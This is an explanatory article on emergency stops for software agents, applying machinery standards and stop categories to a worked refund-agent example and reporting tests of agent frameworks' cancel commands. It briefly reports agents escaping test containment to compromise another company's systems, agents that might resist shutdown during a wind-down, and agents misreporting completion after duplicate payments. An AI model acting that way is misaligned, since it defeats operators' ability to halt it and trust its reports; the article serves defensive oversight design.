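# Emergency stop functions for autonomous software agents

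## What an emergency stop is on a machine, and what there is to stop in a software agent

An emergency stop is the function that ends a machine's dangerous movement when somebody presses the red button once. Companies now also run software agents, which act without a person approving each step. In such an agent, an ordinary program runs a language model in a loop and carries out the actions the model outputs, such as paying a customer or deleting a record. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) reports that American policymakers have proposed requiring "kill switches" for AI systems. Machinery engineers have already described in detail what such a switch has to do.

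The international standard for emergency stops on machines is *Safety of machinery* (2015), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and mostly known to engineers as ISO 13850. It defines an emergency stop as a function, started by a single human action, that averts hazards as they arise or reduces existing ones. The definition covers harm to persons and damage "to machinery or to work in progress". The inclusion of work in progress matters for software, since an agent that handles refunds is unlikely to injure anyone but can ruin a good deal of work.

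The purpose clause also attributes emergencies to the behaviour of persons or to an unexpected hazardous event. ISO notes that an emergency can arise during normal operation as well as from a malfunction. The same is true of a software agent. If somebody has written the wrong refund policy into its instructions, the company can lose money even though every component works as designed.

An emergency stop takes a single action because a person in an emergency has no time to plan. The standard therefore leaves the planning to the designer, who must ensure that the decision to press the stop "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". The dangerous operations must also stop without creating new hazards and "without any further intervention".

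An emergency stop on a machine takes a single press, which is a demanding standard for software. An engineer who has to open a console, find the right process, end it, and then revoke an access key somewhere else can halt an agent, but doing so takes four actions and the knowledge of which four. Even an "Are you sure?" dialog box adds a second action. Machine builders also worry about accidental presses, and one of their remedies is a shroud, a physical barrier that makes the button harder to hit by mistake without requiring a second press.

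The button is also only the visible part of an emergency stop. The European Commission's paper *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* deals mainly with the mushroom-shaped push button, but ISO 13850 has rules for ropes and wires as well. The standard has a separate term, emergency stop equipment, for the safety-related parts of the control system that carry out the function. According to the standard, these typically comprise input, processing and output elements. A red button on a web dashboard is therefore an emergency stop only if the control system behind it actually ends the hazard.

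### Three other ways to halt a machine

A machine, such as a metal press with a guard in front of it, can stop in several ways, most of which are not emergency stops. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, has separate requirements for each.

An operator uses the normal stop when nothing is wrong, such as at the end of a shift. Every machine must have a control that brings it safely to a complete standstill, after which the energy supply to the actuators (the parts that produce motion, such as motors and cylinders) is cut off. The Regulation also allows an operational stop, which leaves the power on when the work requires it, as long as the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition.

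If somebody opens the guard while the press is moving, an interlock on the guard gives a stop command without anyone deciding to stop the press. This is an automatic protective stop, or trip. If one of the interlock's components is missing or broken, the press must stop or be unable to start.

The third case is maintenance. Before a mechanic reaches into the press, someone isolates it by disconnecting it from all its energy sources. The Regulation requires lockable isolators wherever reconnection could endanger somebody, and a safe way to release any energy still stored in the circuits. An emergency stop does not replace isolation. ISO 13850 states that the function does not count as a measure against unexpected start-up, so pressing the red button is not enough to protect a mechanic who then climbs in.

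Writing on AI often treats emergency stops and automatic trips as the same thing. Feldgoise and colleagues use "kill switch" and "emergency shutdown system" for one idea, which they model on the safety instrumented system that halts a refinery or chemical plant when hazardous conditions appear. Under ISO's definition, a shutdown triggered by a measurement rather than a person is not an emergency stop, however drastic its effect. An automatic trip fails when nobody thought to measure the right quantity. An emergency stop can cover hazards that nobody foresaw, but only if someone presses it.

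In addition to defining the emergency stop function, ISO 13850 requires it to override everything else the machine is doing and to stay in force until a person resets it. The designer must also choose a stop category, which determines how and when power is cut.

### Why the stop comes last among the safeguards

ISO classes the emergency stop as a "complementary protective measure" and forbids designers to use it as a substitute for safeguards or other safety functions. The Machinery Regulation likewise allows emergency stop devices only as a backup. Its general principles require manufacturers first to eliminate hazards by design, or reduce them as far as possible, then to add protective measures against the remaining risks, and finally to warn users about any risks that are left.

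The rule exists because an emergency stop works only if someone is present, notices the danger, understands it, reaches the control and presses it. A guard in front of a blade protects people without any of these steps.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a long legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, describes an accident at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator and was caught in the steps, with his shirt tightening around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later. This is a single case, and Perez points to research in which bystanders usually do step in when they see a public conflict. But an escalator is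 about as easy to stop as a machine can be, because the hazard is visible, the button needs no expertise or permission, and pressing it is generally safe. An operator watching a refund agent may have permission to stop it, but can't readily see the hazard, needs expertise to stop the agent, and can't assume that stopping it is safe.

For an agent, the equivalent of guards is limits that apply to every action without anyone watching. The company can cap the size of a refund, require a person's approval above a certain sum, or give the agent access to only one account. If it leaves out the cap because it has a kill switch, it is using the stop as a substitute for a safeguard, which both texts forbid. The stop must not weaken other safeguards either. ISO notes that a magnetic chuck, which grips the workpiece on a machine tool, may have to keep running after the stop because the piece could otherwise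 come loose. Likewise, a software stop should leave fraud checks and logging running.

The exemptions follow from the same reasoning. ISO 13850 does not apply to machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. According to the European Union, this can happen because the device would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not make possible the special measures that the danger requires. If a machine's normal stop already halts it as fast as physically possible, a second button adds no safety and may create false confidence. Hand-held tools are also exempt. The Regulation deals with them in other ways, including a rule that they must not keep running after the operator lets go of the handles.

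The exemption gives a useful test for software, which is whether a stop would shorten the time to the last harmful effect or allow a protective step that would otherwise be impossible. An agent might prepare a payment file all day and send it to the bank in one request at five o'clock. Before five, a stop can prevent the file from being sent. Afterwards, if the bank accepts the file at once and offers no recall, a stop button at the company changes nothing about those payments. The protection has to come before the file is sent, for instance as a second person's approval. A machine that qualifies for the exemption is still dangerous, and the duty to eliminate or reduce its hazards by other means remains.

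### The standard and the law

ISO 13850 is a general standard for emergency stops on many kinds of machine. Where a standard for a particular machine differs from it, the machine-specific standard takes precedence. ISO confirmed the current third edition in December 2020 and has had it under periodic review since 15 October 2025, so a revision is possible.

The Machinery Regulation is binding law, and section 1.2.4.3 of its Annex III covers emergency stops. The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006, which already required emergency stops on most machines. An amendment of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps that date but changes how the rules on AI apply to machines. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from a French organisation that follows occupational risks, the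 requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will come through the Machinery Regulation instead of directly from the EU's AI Act. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them.

These rules don't bind the operator of a refund agent. The Regulation defines machinery as linked parts "at least one of which moves", and a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health. An agent that only sends requests over a network has no moving parts. The AI Act comes closer. It requires that people can interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts them in a safe state, which is roughly a condition in which people can leave them unattended. Perez points out that the Act gives little detail on what a safe state is or who may press the button. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found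 binding stopping requirements in only seven.

Perez also examined 1,213 incidents of harm from AI and found no stop in roughly eighty percent of them. Where a stop had been possible but absent, the missing element was mostly technical capacity for agents, and mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms. Two language models coded the incidents under a protocol that Perez set in advance, so the exact shares deserve some caution. If the finding on agents is even roughly right, legally requiring a stop button will not help much until someone works out what the button should be connected to.

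### How an agent acts

On a machine, the chain from command to harm is short. A control signal switches on an actuator, which moves a part that can hurt someone. A software agent's chain has more links, and more parties own them. Perez describes agentic systems as language models combined with tools, credentials, cloud infrastructure, human users and other elements. A single refund involves the following links.

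1. An ordinary program, the harness, sends the model a text. It contains the customer's complaint, the order record and a description of the tools on offer.
2. The model returns text of its own. Part of that text can be a tool call, a structured request such as "refund order 5512, 40 euros". So far nothing outside the agent has changed.
3. The harness reads the tool call and executes it. It sends a request over the network to a payment service, together with a credential, which is a key or token that the service accepts as proof of the company's authority.
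4. The payment service checks the credential and changes its own records. The customer is now owed 40 euros. This change outside the agent is the side effect.
5. The harness adds the service's reply to the text and runs the model again. The loop continues until the model asks for nothing more or the harness ends it.

The model only produces text and never contacts the payment service itself, so a tool call that the harness doesn't execute does no harm outside. The step from 2 to 3 is an attractive place for a stop because the company owns the harness and blocking a call there leaves nothing to repair. Stopping only the model is weaker, because the harness can still execute any tool calls already in its queue.

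The payment service can check the credential, or key, that a request carries, but not the model or harness behind it. Any other program with the same key can therefore go on making refunds after the agent has stopped. Withdrawing the key blocks new requests from the agent and all of these programs at once. It is the nearest software equivalent to isolating a machine from its energy supply, and the better choice when an engineer wants to repair a stopped agent without the risk that it restarts during the work.

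People can also intervene at other points. Feldgoise and colleagues list measures that include disconnecting a chip or a whole data centre, blocking network addresses, restricting access to a model and blocking a harness. The party with the technical power to act at each point may not be the developer or owner of the technology. A retailer that rents its model from an AI company and sends its payments through a bank controls the harness and its own copies of the credentials, but not the chips or the bank, so its emergency stop can act only on the harness and those copies.

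### What remains after the halt

When a press stops, the hazard usually stops too, because the danger comes from its motion. Machinery law covers exceptions, such as raised parts that can fall and circuits that can hold energy after the supply is cut. But an operator who sees the machine at rest can ordinarily conclude that the danger is over.

The same conclusion can't be drawn about an agent, because its harm lies in changed records, which stay changed after the agent stops. Perez mentions that an agent can liquidate a portfolio or erase a filesystem. Halting it one second later would not restore the shares or the files. Some effects also develop further without the agent. A bank that has accepted a payment instruction will still pay it, and a customer who has received an email promising a refund may spend the money.

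The records also often belong to somebody else. Perez recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents under test escaped onto the open internet, and about 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and shut it down but could not tell where it came from. OpenAI took four more days to identify its own agents as the source. A working stop at OpenAI could have halted the agents if anyone there had known to use it, but it could not have repaired Hugging Face's systems.

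An agent's emergency stop can do less than the definition in ISO 13850 might suggest. It can avert effects that have not yet happened, but it can reduce existing harm only if something still running is making that harm grow.

### The refund agent

A made-up example shows the quantities involved. An online retailer runs an agent that handles refunds. It has 20 workers, identical copies of the loop that run in parallel, each dealing with one order at a time. A refund call takes 6 seconds from start to finish, and each worker begins the next one immediately. One worker thus completes 10 refunds a minute, and the agent as a whole completes

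20 × (60 ÷ 6) = 200 refunds a minute.

That is one refund every 0.3 seconds on average, with 20 under way at any moment.

For each refund, the harness writes an entry in the retailer's ledger, then sends a payment instruction to the bank, and then emails the customer. With three side effects per refund, the agent produces 600 side effects a minute. The retailer's staff can correct the ledger, but the payment instruction and the email have gone to the bank and the customer. If a worker stops between the first step and the second, the ledger records a payment for which the harness has sent no instruction.

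Now let somebody edit the returns policy carelessly, so that the agent begins to refund orders that customers have kept. Nothing crashes and no component reports an error. Write *r* for the rate of refunds, *D* for the delay before a person presses the stop, and *L* for the stop latency, the time from the press to the last side effect the agent causes. The number of wrong refunds is then at most

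*r* × (*D* + *L*),

if every refund in that period is a wrong one. With a delay of five minutes, 1,000 customers have their refunds before anyone touches the button. A latency of 6 seconds, enough for every worker to finish its current call, adds at most 20 more. In this case a faster stop would save a few refunds and a faster decision would save hundreds, which is one more reason for a cap that needs no decision at all.

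The agent has two other parts that are not among the 20 workers. One is a sub-agent, a second model running in its own loop, which the refund agent started to handle disputed orders. The other is a nightly scheduled job that retries the day's failed refunds. If an operator ends all 20 workers at four in the afternoon, the rate on the dashboard will fall to zero, but the sub-agent may still be issuing refunds on disputed orders. At two in the morning, the scheduler will start the nightly job, which will find the interrupted refunds and try to complete them.

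## Stop categories: cutting off at once, winding down, or holding

If the retailer's operator ends all 20 refund workers at the same instant, some refunds are left half done. Machine builders face a similar problem when somebody presses the emergency stop button while a robot arm is carrying a load, and they deal with it by choosing a stop category. The categories come from IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard on the electrical equipment of machines, which ISO 13850 refers to for electrical details.

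JVL, a motor manufacturer, reproduces the definitions in one of its manuals. A category 0 stop removes power from the machine's actuators immediately. In a category 1 stop, the actuators keep their power until they have brought the machine to a halt, and then lose it. A category 2 stop also halts the machine under power, but the power stays on afterwards. Engineers call category 0 "uncontrolled" and the other two "controlled". Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* explains that these terms refer only to whether the actuators have power while the machine is stopping.

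Universal Robots' *Glossary* describes the categories for a robot arm. In category 0, each joint brakes as fast as possible, so the arm can leave its programmed path. In category 1, the arm continues along the path while it slows down, then loses power as soon as it stands still. After a category 2 stop, the power stays available, so the motors can hold the arm in position. According to the section *Protective stop and emergency stop* in the manual for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, the motors brake the robot in a category 1 stop, and the controller removes their power after about one second.

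Category 0 is the simplest of the three because the control system only has to cut the power. It isn't always the quickest, since a heavy part without a brake keeps turning after the power is gone. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns operators to stay out of the area while an axis coasts down.

### Why an emergency stop must end with the power off

ISO 13850 allows categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop and leaves the choice between them to a risk assessment of the machine. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, rules out category 2 when there is danger and reserves it for changes of operating mode. Eaton, which makes electrical equipment, gives the same warning.

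The European Commission's guide to the Machinery Directive explains that a fault in the control system could restart a stopped machine if its actuators still had power. The guide therefore treats the monitoring of a powered stop as a safety-related part of the control system, which must be reliable enough for that role. Cutting power to the actuators prevents a faulty start command from moving them.

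No single category suits every machine, so the designer has to decide in advance how each one will stop. According to the Commission's guide, cutting power immediately is enough in some cases, while other machines need power during the stop. Some also need it afterwards for certain components, for example to prevent parts from falling. ISO says that stopping a machine appropriately may require a particular rate of deceleration or a predetermined shutdown sequence.

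### What counts as power in an agent

A software agent has no motors, so its "power" needs a different definition. It can mean either computation or the authority to cause effects. An operator removes computation by killing the process, which makes the operating system end the running program at once. To remove authority, the operator revokes the agent's credentials or closes a gate, a checkpoint outside the agent that every side effect must pass.

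Suppose the harness sends a payment instruction to the bank and the operator kills the process half a second later. The agent stops, but the bank already has the instruction and pays. No program is left to receive the bank's reply, so the ledger never shows whether the payment went through. If the operator revoked the credential at that moment instead, the payment might still go through, if the instruction had passed its commit point, after which the sender can't withdraw it alone. But the harness would still be running and could record the reply. Killing the process also leaves the credential valid for the sub-agent and the nightly job.

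If the operator instead closes the gate but leaves the process running, the model keeps writing tool calls and the harness keeps sending requests, but the gate blocks them all. The retailer pays for some useless computing, but no customer receives a refund.

For a software agent, the authority to act is a better counterpart to a machine's power than computation is. The machine definitions concern power to the actuators, and a robot's control computer is not an actuator, so it can keep calculating throughout a category 0 stop without moving the arm.

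Removing an agent's authority works only if it covers every route to a side effect. Perez warns that stopping an agent at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere, and that a capable system may work around the attempt. A live process is a hazard if it has a second, forgotten credential, so it makes sense to kill the process as well after removing its authority. The operator also has to end the computation when the computation itself is the hazard, such as when an agent is running up an enormous bill for rented processors.

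### Category 0: cutting off at once

The software counterpart of category 0 closes the gate, revokes the credentials and then kills the processes, without waiting for anything to finish. If the operator kills the processes before revoking the credentials, another program can use those credentials in between.

An immediate stop cuts off every sequence of actions at whatever point it has reached. The developers of the Java programming language dealt with this problem on a small scale for more than two decades. A Java program can run several threads, which are parallel strands of work that share the same memory. A thread that is changing shared data holds a lock on it so that no other thread sees the data half changed. Java originally had a command, `Thread.stop`, that let one thread force another to end.

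OpenJDK's *Java Thread Primitive Deprecation* (2024), a note from the project that develops Java, explains that Java's command for stopping a thread raised an error in that thread, which then released every lock it held. If the thread was halfway through a change, other threads could then read the inconsistent data and behave unpredictably. The user received no warning, and the damage might surface hours or even days later.

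Programmers could in theory have caught the error and repaired the data, but OpenJDK considered this nearly impossible because the error could arise at almost any line of the program and a second stop could interrupt the repair. The project advised against using the command from 1998. It removed the command completely in version 26 of Java's development kit, according to OpenJDK's *Release Note*.

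The comparison with an agent is imperfect because killing a whole process discards its memory, including any inconsistent data, so Java's exact problem disappears. But the data that matters to a refund agent is in the ledger, the bank's records and the customer's inbox, which all outlive the process. A database can usually undo its own half-written change, but no ordinary transaction covers a ledger, a bank and an email together. The retailer may not notice a mismatch until it closes its accounts at the end of the month.

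Java's history is a good reason to avoid using forced stops routinely, but a weaker one in an emergency, when ending the harm may be worth some wrong ledger entries. An agent that might face a category 0 stop should at least log each step before taking it, so that staff can later find the refunds it left unfinished.

### Category 1: winding down against a deadline

OpenJDK recommends replacing `Thread.stop` with a shared variable. One thread changes the variable to signal that another should stop, and the other checks it regularly and finishes in an orderly way. If the target thread is waiting for something, such as input, a separate command can interrupt the wait. OpenJDK concedes that no technique works in general for a thread that doesn't respond, and that `Thread.stop` would not have worked on such a thread either.

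This kind of stop works only if the program being stopped carries it out. That is acceptable for a routine shutdown, but in an emergency the operator can't assume that the program still behaves as intended.

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers in groups called pods, adds a deadline. When an operator deletes a pod, Kubernetes first runs the pod's clean-up script, if it has one. It then sends each main process a TERM signal, which the process can use to finish its work but can also ignore. When the grace period ends, Kubernetes sends anything still running a KILL signal, which a process can't ignore. Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, part of the version 1.35 documentation, and *Termination of Pods*, a draft page from June 2026, both give a default grace period of 30 seconds, with a single 2-second extension if the clean-up script is still running when that period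 ends.

A wind-down needs a deadline to count as a category 1 stop. Read literally, the IEC definition removes power only once the machine has stopped, so a machine that never stopped would stay under power indefinitely. Manufacturers avoid this with a timer. ABB's controller cuts the power after about a second, and wenglor describes category 1 as a "time-delayed disconnection". Schneider Electric states that the controlled braking in a category 1 stop is not safety-relevant. Safety then depends on the final removal of power, which has to work even if the braking fails.

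An agent's wind-down counts as category 1 only if the agent's authority to act ends at a fixed deadline, even if the wind-down hasn't finished.

1. The stop command closes the gate to all new work and starts a timer outside the agent.
2. The gate continues to admit a short list of actions, chosen in advance, that bring work already begun to an orderly end.
3. When that work is complete or the timer runs out, whichever comes first, the stop revokes all remaining authority.
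4. The stop kills the processes and records which pieces of work missed the deadline.

If everything goes well, a category 1 stop leaves consistent records and no half-finished work. Any work that misses the deadline ends up as it would after a category 0 stop.

Kubernetes provides much of this, but its normal deletion procedure is not an emergency stop for an agent, because it stops the agent's processes without revoking its credentials. The default deadline of 30 seconds is also long for a fast agent. If the retailer's workers ignored the TERM signal and kept taking new orders at their usual rate of 200 refunds a minute, they would issue 100 more refunds before Kubernetes killed them.

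The full grace period also begins again if the Kubernetes program that manages a server restarts while waiting for processes to end. A restart after 20 seconds would extend the wait to at least 50 seconds, or about 167 refunds. For machines, the European Union requires that a power or network interruption not prevent a stop once someone has commanded it. An agent's deadline should likewise be a fixed clock time, stored where a restart can't reset it.

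An operator who does not want to wait can force the deletion, but Kubernetes then removes the pod from its records without waiting for confirmation that the processes have ended. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the processes may continue to run indefinitely, so the pod's absence from those records is not evidence that the stop has worked.

### Who carries out the wind-down

One objection to winding down is that it lets a faulty agent keep acting. If the model has misunderstood its task, or somebody has planted false instructions in a customer's message, the model should not decide how to finish. This worry has grown as models have become more capable. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical challenge for safety testing. An agent given 30 seconds'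 notice of its shutdown could use that time to try to prevent it.

The objection holds for any wind-down that the agent carries out itself, but a separate, fixed program can wind the task down instead, using the harness's log of the agent's steps. Engineers can write and test this program before the agent goes into service, and give it its own credential that permits only the few actions on its list. The model's tool calls then stop having any effect as soon as somebody presses the button.

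A fixed program can handle only the situations its engineers foresaw, and it depends on a log that a faulty harness may have written incorrectly. It suits refunds because each one consists of the same three steps. An agent that is reorganising a company's files, however, may be in the middle of a sequence it invented ten minutes earlier, which no program written in advance could complete. In that case, it is better to stop the agent at once and leave the remaining work to a person, even though letting the model finish would be more convenient.

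### Category 2: holding

An operator pauses an agent by stopping the harness from executing tool calls while leaving the agent's process, memory and credentials in place. The agent can resume within seconds, with every conversation intact. Pause buttons on dashboards often work this way.

A paused agent with live credentials is in a category 2 stop. A bug in the harness, a mistaken click on "resume" or another program with the same key can still cause another refund. The retailer would need to monitor the pause, as machine builders must monitor a powered stop, for instance by checking for payment instructions under the agent's key and revoking the key if any arrive.

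Pausing can also harm other programs. OpenJDK's *Release Note* on Java's commands to suspend and resume a thread announces their future removal. *Deprecated Thread Methods (stop, suspend, resume)*, a reference page from the security company Xygeni, describes them as prone to deadlock. A suspended thread keeps its locks, so any thread that needs the same data has to wait, possibly forever. An agent that pauses while it has a customer's account locked can block staff who are trying to correct that account.

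Operators often want a pause to examine the agent's memory before it disappears, but this doesn't require category 2. If the stop revokes the credentials and closes the gate but leaves the process alive, the agent loses its power to act, and an engineer can inspect it safely as long as no other route to a side effect remains.

### Choosing for the refund agent

If a refund's three steps take 2 seconds each and the 20 workers are spread evenly across them, about 7 workers will be writing to the ledger, 7 sending payment instructions and 6 sending emails when the operator presses the stop.

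If the stop cuts everything off at once, about 13 refunds will be in the ledger but incomplete. Some of these customers won't have been paid, and others will have been paid but not emailed. If the stop lets every worker finish its refund, the ledger will be correct, but up to 14 customers who might not have received a wrong refund will get one. At 40 euros each, that costs up to 560 euros.

The retailer can avoid most of both problems by treating the three kinds of authority differently, much as a machine can cut power to one component and keep it on for another. The gate blocks all payment instructions and emails from the moment of the press. A fixed program then has 10 seconds to go through the 20 open refunds and mark each ledger entry as paid, not paid or unknown. After that, the program also loses its access. Payments and emails get a category 0 stop, and the ledger gets category 1.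 No further refunds can be issued during the 10 seconds, but the stop latency is longer because the program's last ledger entry counts as a side effect.

This is the right design for the carelessly edited returns policy, where the harness and its log still work as intended. If somebody has broken into the harness, the log may be false, and a program that relies on it could fill the ledger with errors, so category 0 is then the better choice for the ledger as well. Universal Robots arms similarly use category 0 when a fault occurs in the safety-related parts of the control system. The operator can't be expected to tell a bad policy from a break-in, so the stop function should check that the log is intact and skip the wind-down if the check fails.

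Category 2 is useful when the retailer needs to pause the agent but nothing is going wrong. If the bank announces ten minutes of maintenance, the operator can hold the workers with their open cases in memory and let them continue when the bank is back. An unexpected refund during the pause would be a nuisance, but the retailer could correct it. If the agent's refunds look suspicious, the operator should use the emergency stop instead.

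## Actions already under way when the stop is pressed

Whichever stop category the retailer chooses, some payment instructions will already be on their way to the bank when the operator presses the button. The stop can still prevent a payment only if the instruction has not passed the commit point, the moment after which the sender of an action can no longer withdraw it on its own. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a study of stop commands in software for building agents, gives the examples of handing off an email for delivery and sending the request that captures a payment.

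A sender that can't undo an action on its own can often still ask for help. The retailer can ask the bank to recall a payment or the customer to return it, but someone else then decides whether the money comes back.

### The stages of one refund

A refund of 40 euros for order 5512 goes through five stages, and a stop can do something different at each.

1. **Planned.** The model has returned a tool call, but the harness hasn't executed it. The stop can discard the call.
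2. **Sent.** The instruction is on the network or in the bank's incoming queue. Nothing at the retailer can catch it any more.
3. **Accepted.** The bank has checked the credential and queued the payment, but no money has moved. The stop can prevent the payment only if the bank lets its customers cancel queued instructions and the cancellation arrives in time.
4. **Committed.** The bank has paid. The retailer can now only try to offset the payment with a new action, such as asking the customer for the money.
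5. **Acknowledged.** The bank's reply has reached the harness. The stop can't change the payment, but the retailer at least knows that it happened and can correct the ledger.

An action is in flight from the moment the harness sends it until the retailer knows its outcome.

The commit point depends on the bank's rules. If the bank does not allow cancellation, the retailer loses control as soon as it sends the instruction, even if the money moves an hour later. If the bank allows cancellation, the commit point is the moment of payment, which gives a stop more time to take effect.

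Some actions take effect in more than one step. A card payment often has two phases, an authorisation that reserves the money and a capture that collects it. Khan notes that a company with such a payment service has to choose which phase needs a person's approval, usually the irrevocable one. If a stop blocks the capture, the authorisation still stands, and somebody has to release it separately.

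A more drastic stop does not halt actions that are further along this sequence. Perez lists the places where someone could interrupt an agent, down to the power supply of the hardware it runs on. Cutting the power does not undo external effects, and it may corrupt the logs the retailer needs to find out which payments it had sent.

### When no reply arrives

The harness may send the instruction for order 5512 and never receive a reply, either because of an ordinary network fault or because a category 0 stop kills it while it waits. After such a timeout, the sender can't determine whether the server did the work or whether it is safe to try again, according to the draft internet standard *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025).

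The bank's silence has at least three possible explanations: the instruction was lost before it reached the bank, the bank paid but its reply was lost, or the instruction is still on its way. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, a study of duplicate actions by agents, Li (2026) calls such situations observation-equivalent because the sender sees the same thing in each.

The obvious remedy is to look at the bank's records. If the payment is there, the question is settled. If it isn't, the instruction may be lost or merely late, and Li proves that no amount of checking can reliably tell the sender which. The proof compares two cases:

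- In the first case, the instruction is lost for good. Any procedure that is certain to get the customer paid must therefore send it again, at the latest after some time *T*.
- In the second case, the original instruction is delayed by more than *T* + *λ*, where *λ* is the time a payment takes to appear in the bank's records. Until the procedure sends the instruction again, every check gives the same result as in the first case. The procedure therefore sends it again here too, the delayed original arrives afterwards, and the customer receives two payments.

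Checking works if the sender knows the longest possible delay, *Δ*, because it can then wait for *Δ* + *λ* and check once. Li points out that few services document such a limit.

The same reasoning applies to a stop, even though the retailer no longer wants to resend anything. A clean-up program that finds no payment in the bank's records can mark the refund "not paid" only after *Δ* + *λ* has passed. If the bank processes or rejects every instruction within 60 seconds and its records lag by 5 seconds, the program has to wait 65 seconds. A program that has only 10 seconds must mark the refund "unknown" and leave it for someone to check later. The retailer could shorten the wait by putting an expiry time in each instruction, if the bank agrees to refuse expired ones.

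Li also measured how agents handle unknown outcomes. The experiment introduced twelve kinds of fault into six simulated services, including billing and email, over 25,930 runs with nine recent models. When only the reply was lost, the strongest models checked before retrying and duplicated the action in 0.5 percent of runs, but they duplicated it in 56 percent when the original request was still in flight.

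In 90 percent of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. An agent's account of its last actions is therefore weak evidence after a stop, so the retailer should instead compare its ledger with the bank's records.

### Finding out with an idempotency key

An idempotency key is a unique label that the sender attaches to a request so that the receiver can recognise a repeat. Under Jena and Dalal's draft, a server that receives a repeat after finishing the original request returns the stored result without doing the work again. If it is still processing the original, it returns a conflict error. If the key is new, it processes the request normally.

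A sender that has lost a reply can repeat the request with the same key until it gets an answer. Li proves that the request then takes effect exactly once, provided the server acts on each key at most once and returns the original outcome for repeats. If the original request arrives after a repeat, the server recognises its key and ignores it.

In Li's experiment, offering a key on every request that changed something reduced duplicates from 28 to 4 percent. Even waiting an hour in each run reduced duplicates less when some requests took up to two hours to arrive. With keys, all the remaining duplicates came from agents that omitted the key on the first attempt or changed it on the second. The harness should therefore create the key itself, for instance from the order number, and log it before sending the request.

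If the bank never received the original instruction, repeating it with the same key makes the payment. The retailer wants this after a network fault, but not after a stop for wrong refunds. After such a stop, the clean-up program should instead query the bank for the key's status. If the bank offers no such query, the program has to wait and check whether the payment was made.

Keys can also expire, because the draft lets servers delete old ones under a published policy. A server that has deleted a key will treat a repeated request as new, so an engineer who repeats Friday's refunds on Monday because their outcome is unknown could pay some customers twice. The draft expired in April 2026, but it lists Stripe, Adyen and PayPal among the payment companies that already use some form of key.

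### How many refunds land after the press

Stop latency is the time the command needs to take effect, plus any further time that actions already under way continue before they commit.

The retailer's 20 workers complete 200 refunds a minute, or about 3.3 a second. For now, we treat each refund as a single action that commits at the end of its 6-second call. If the stop takes 2 seconds to take effect, about 7 refunds commit in that time, and the workers that finish them start new ones. That leaves 20 refunds in progress when the stop takes effect. If the stop only prevents workers from starting new refunds, those 20 will also commit, for a total of about 27 after the stop is pressed.

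In general, let *r* be the rate of refunds, *T* the time the stop takes to take effect and *c* the time from the start of a refund to its commit point. The number that land after the press is

*r* × (*T* + *c*) = 3.33 × (2 + 6) ≈ 27,

and the stop latency is *T* + *c*, or 8 seconds.

A gate at the commit point changes the result. It refuses every refund that reaches it after the first 2 seconds, however long ago a worker started it. The time *c* drops out of the formula, leaving

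*r* × *T* = 3.33 × 2 ≈ 7.

At 40 euros per refund, the gate saves about 800 euros. It would save far more if the actions were slower. If each refund took ten minutes from start to commit, a stop without a gate would let refunds go through for ten minutes after it was pressed.

Without a gate, the number of payments that commit after the stop is pressed also depends on where the payment comes in the refund. If the ledger entry, payment and email take 2 seconds each, the payment commits after 4 seconds instead of 6, and about 20 payments commit after the stop is pressed. With the gate, the number is still about 7.

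In practice the retailer can only put its gate close to the commit point, because the bank makes the payment. If an instruction takes one more second to reach the bank and commit, about 10 payments go through after the press instead of 7. Khan has the same reservation about gates in general, because a gate can't recall a payment request it has already let through.

### What agent frameworks do with a stop command

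The calculation assumes that the stop takes effect after 2 seconds. Many developers build their harness on a framework, a library that runs the model, executes its tool calls and offers commands to pause or cancel a run. In July 2026, Khan tested six open-source frameworks to see whether these commands work as operators expect.

Khan sets out that expectation as a "barrier contract" with four clauses:

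- While a run waits for a person's approval, none of the side effects that the stop is meant to control happens.
- A side effect that the person rejects never happens.
- When a run resumes, each side effect happens at most once.
- Once the caller, meaning the program or person that started the run, sees that it has been cancelled or has timed out, no further side effect lands.

No framework formally promises all this. Khan derives the contract from the commands' names, the documentation and practitioners' advice. LangGraph's documentation, for example, says that a pause lets developers "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input", without adding that other branches may continue. The clauses seem to me a fair reading of what someone pressing a stop button would expect, but the results show gaps between expectation and behaviour, not necessarily bugs.

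The tests use no language model. For each test, Khan wrote a minimal workflow out of ordinary functions and represented every side effect with a log entry showing exactly when it happened. Khan decided beforehand what would count as a violation, so each test has a yes-or-no answer. Every result was the same in at least three separate computing environments.

| Framework | Does a parallel action go ahead during an approval pause? | Does an effect land after cancellation? | Does an effect land after a reported timeout? |
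|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes for tools on a separate thread, no for asynchronous tools | Yes, with an external time limit |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | Yes for tools on a separate thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | Yes for tools on a separate thread, no for asynchronous tools | Yes, with an external time limit |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Yes for tools on a separate thread, no for asynchronous tools | No, and it refuses to set a time limit on tools it can't interrupt |
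| CrewAI | Offers no approval before an action | Yes | No, but it reports the timeout only after the effect has landed |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes, even for asynchronous tools | Yes |

Khan also found that some frameworks repeat a completed action when a paused run resumes, which is a problem for the reset.

#### Approval pauses

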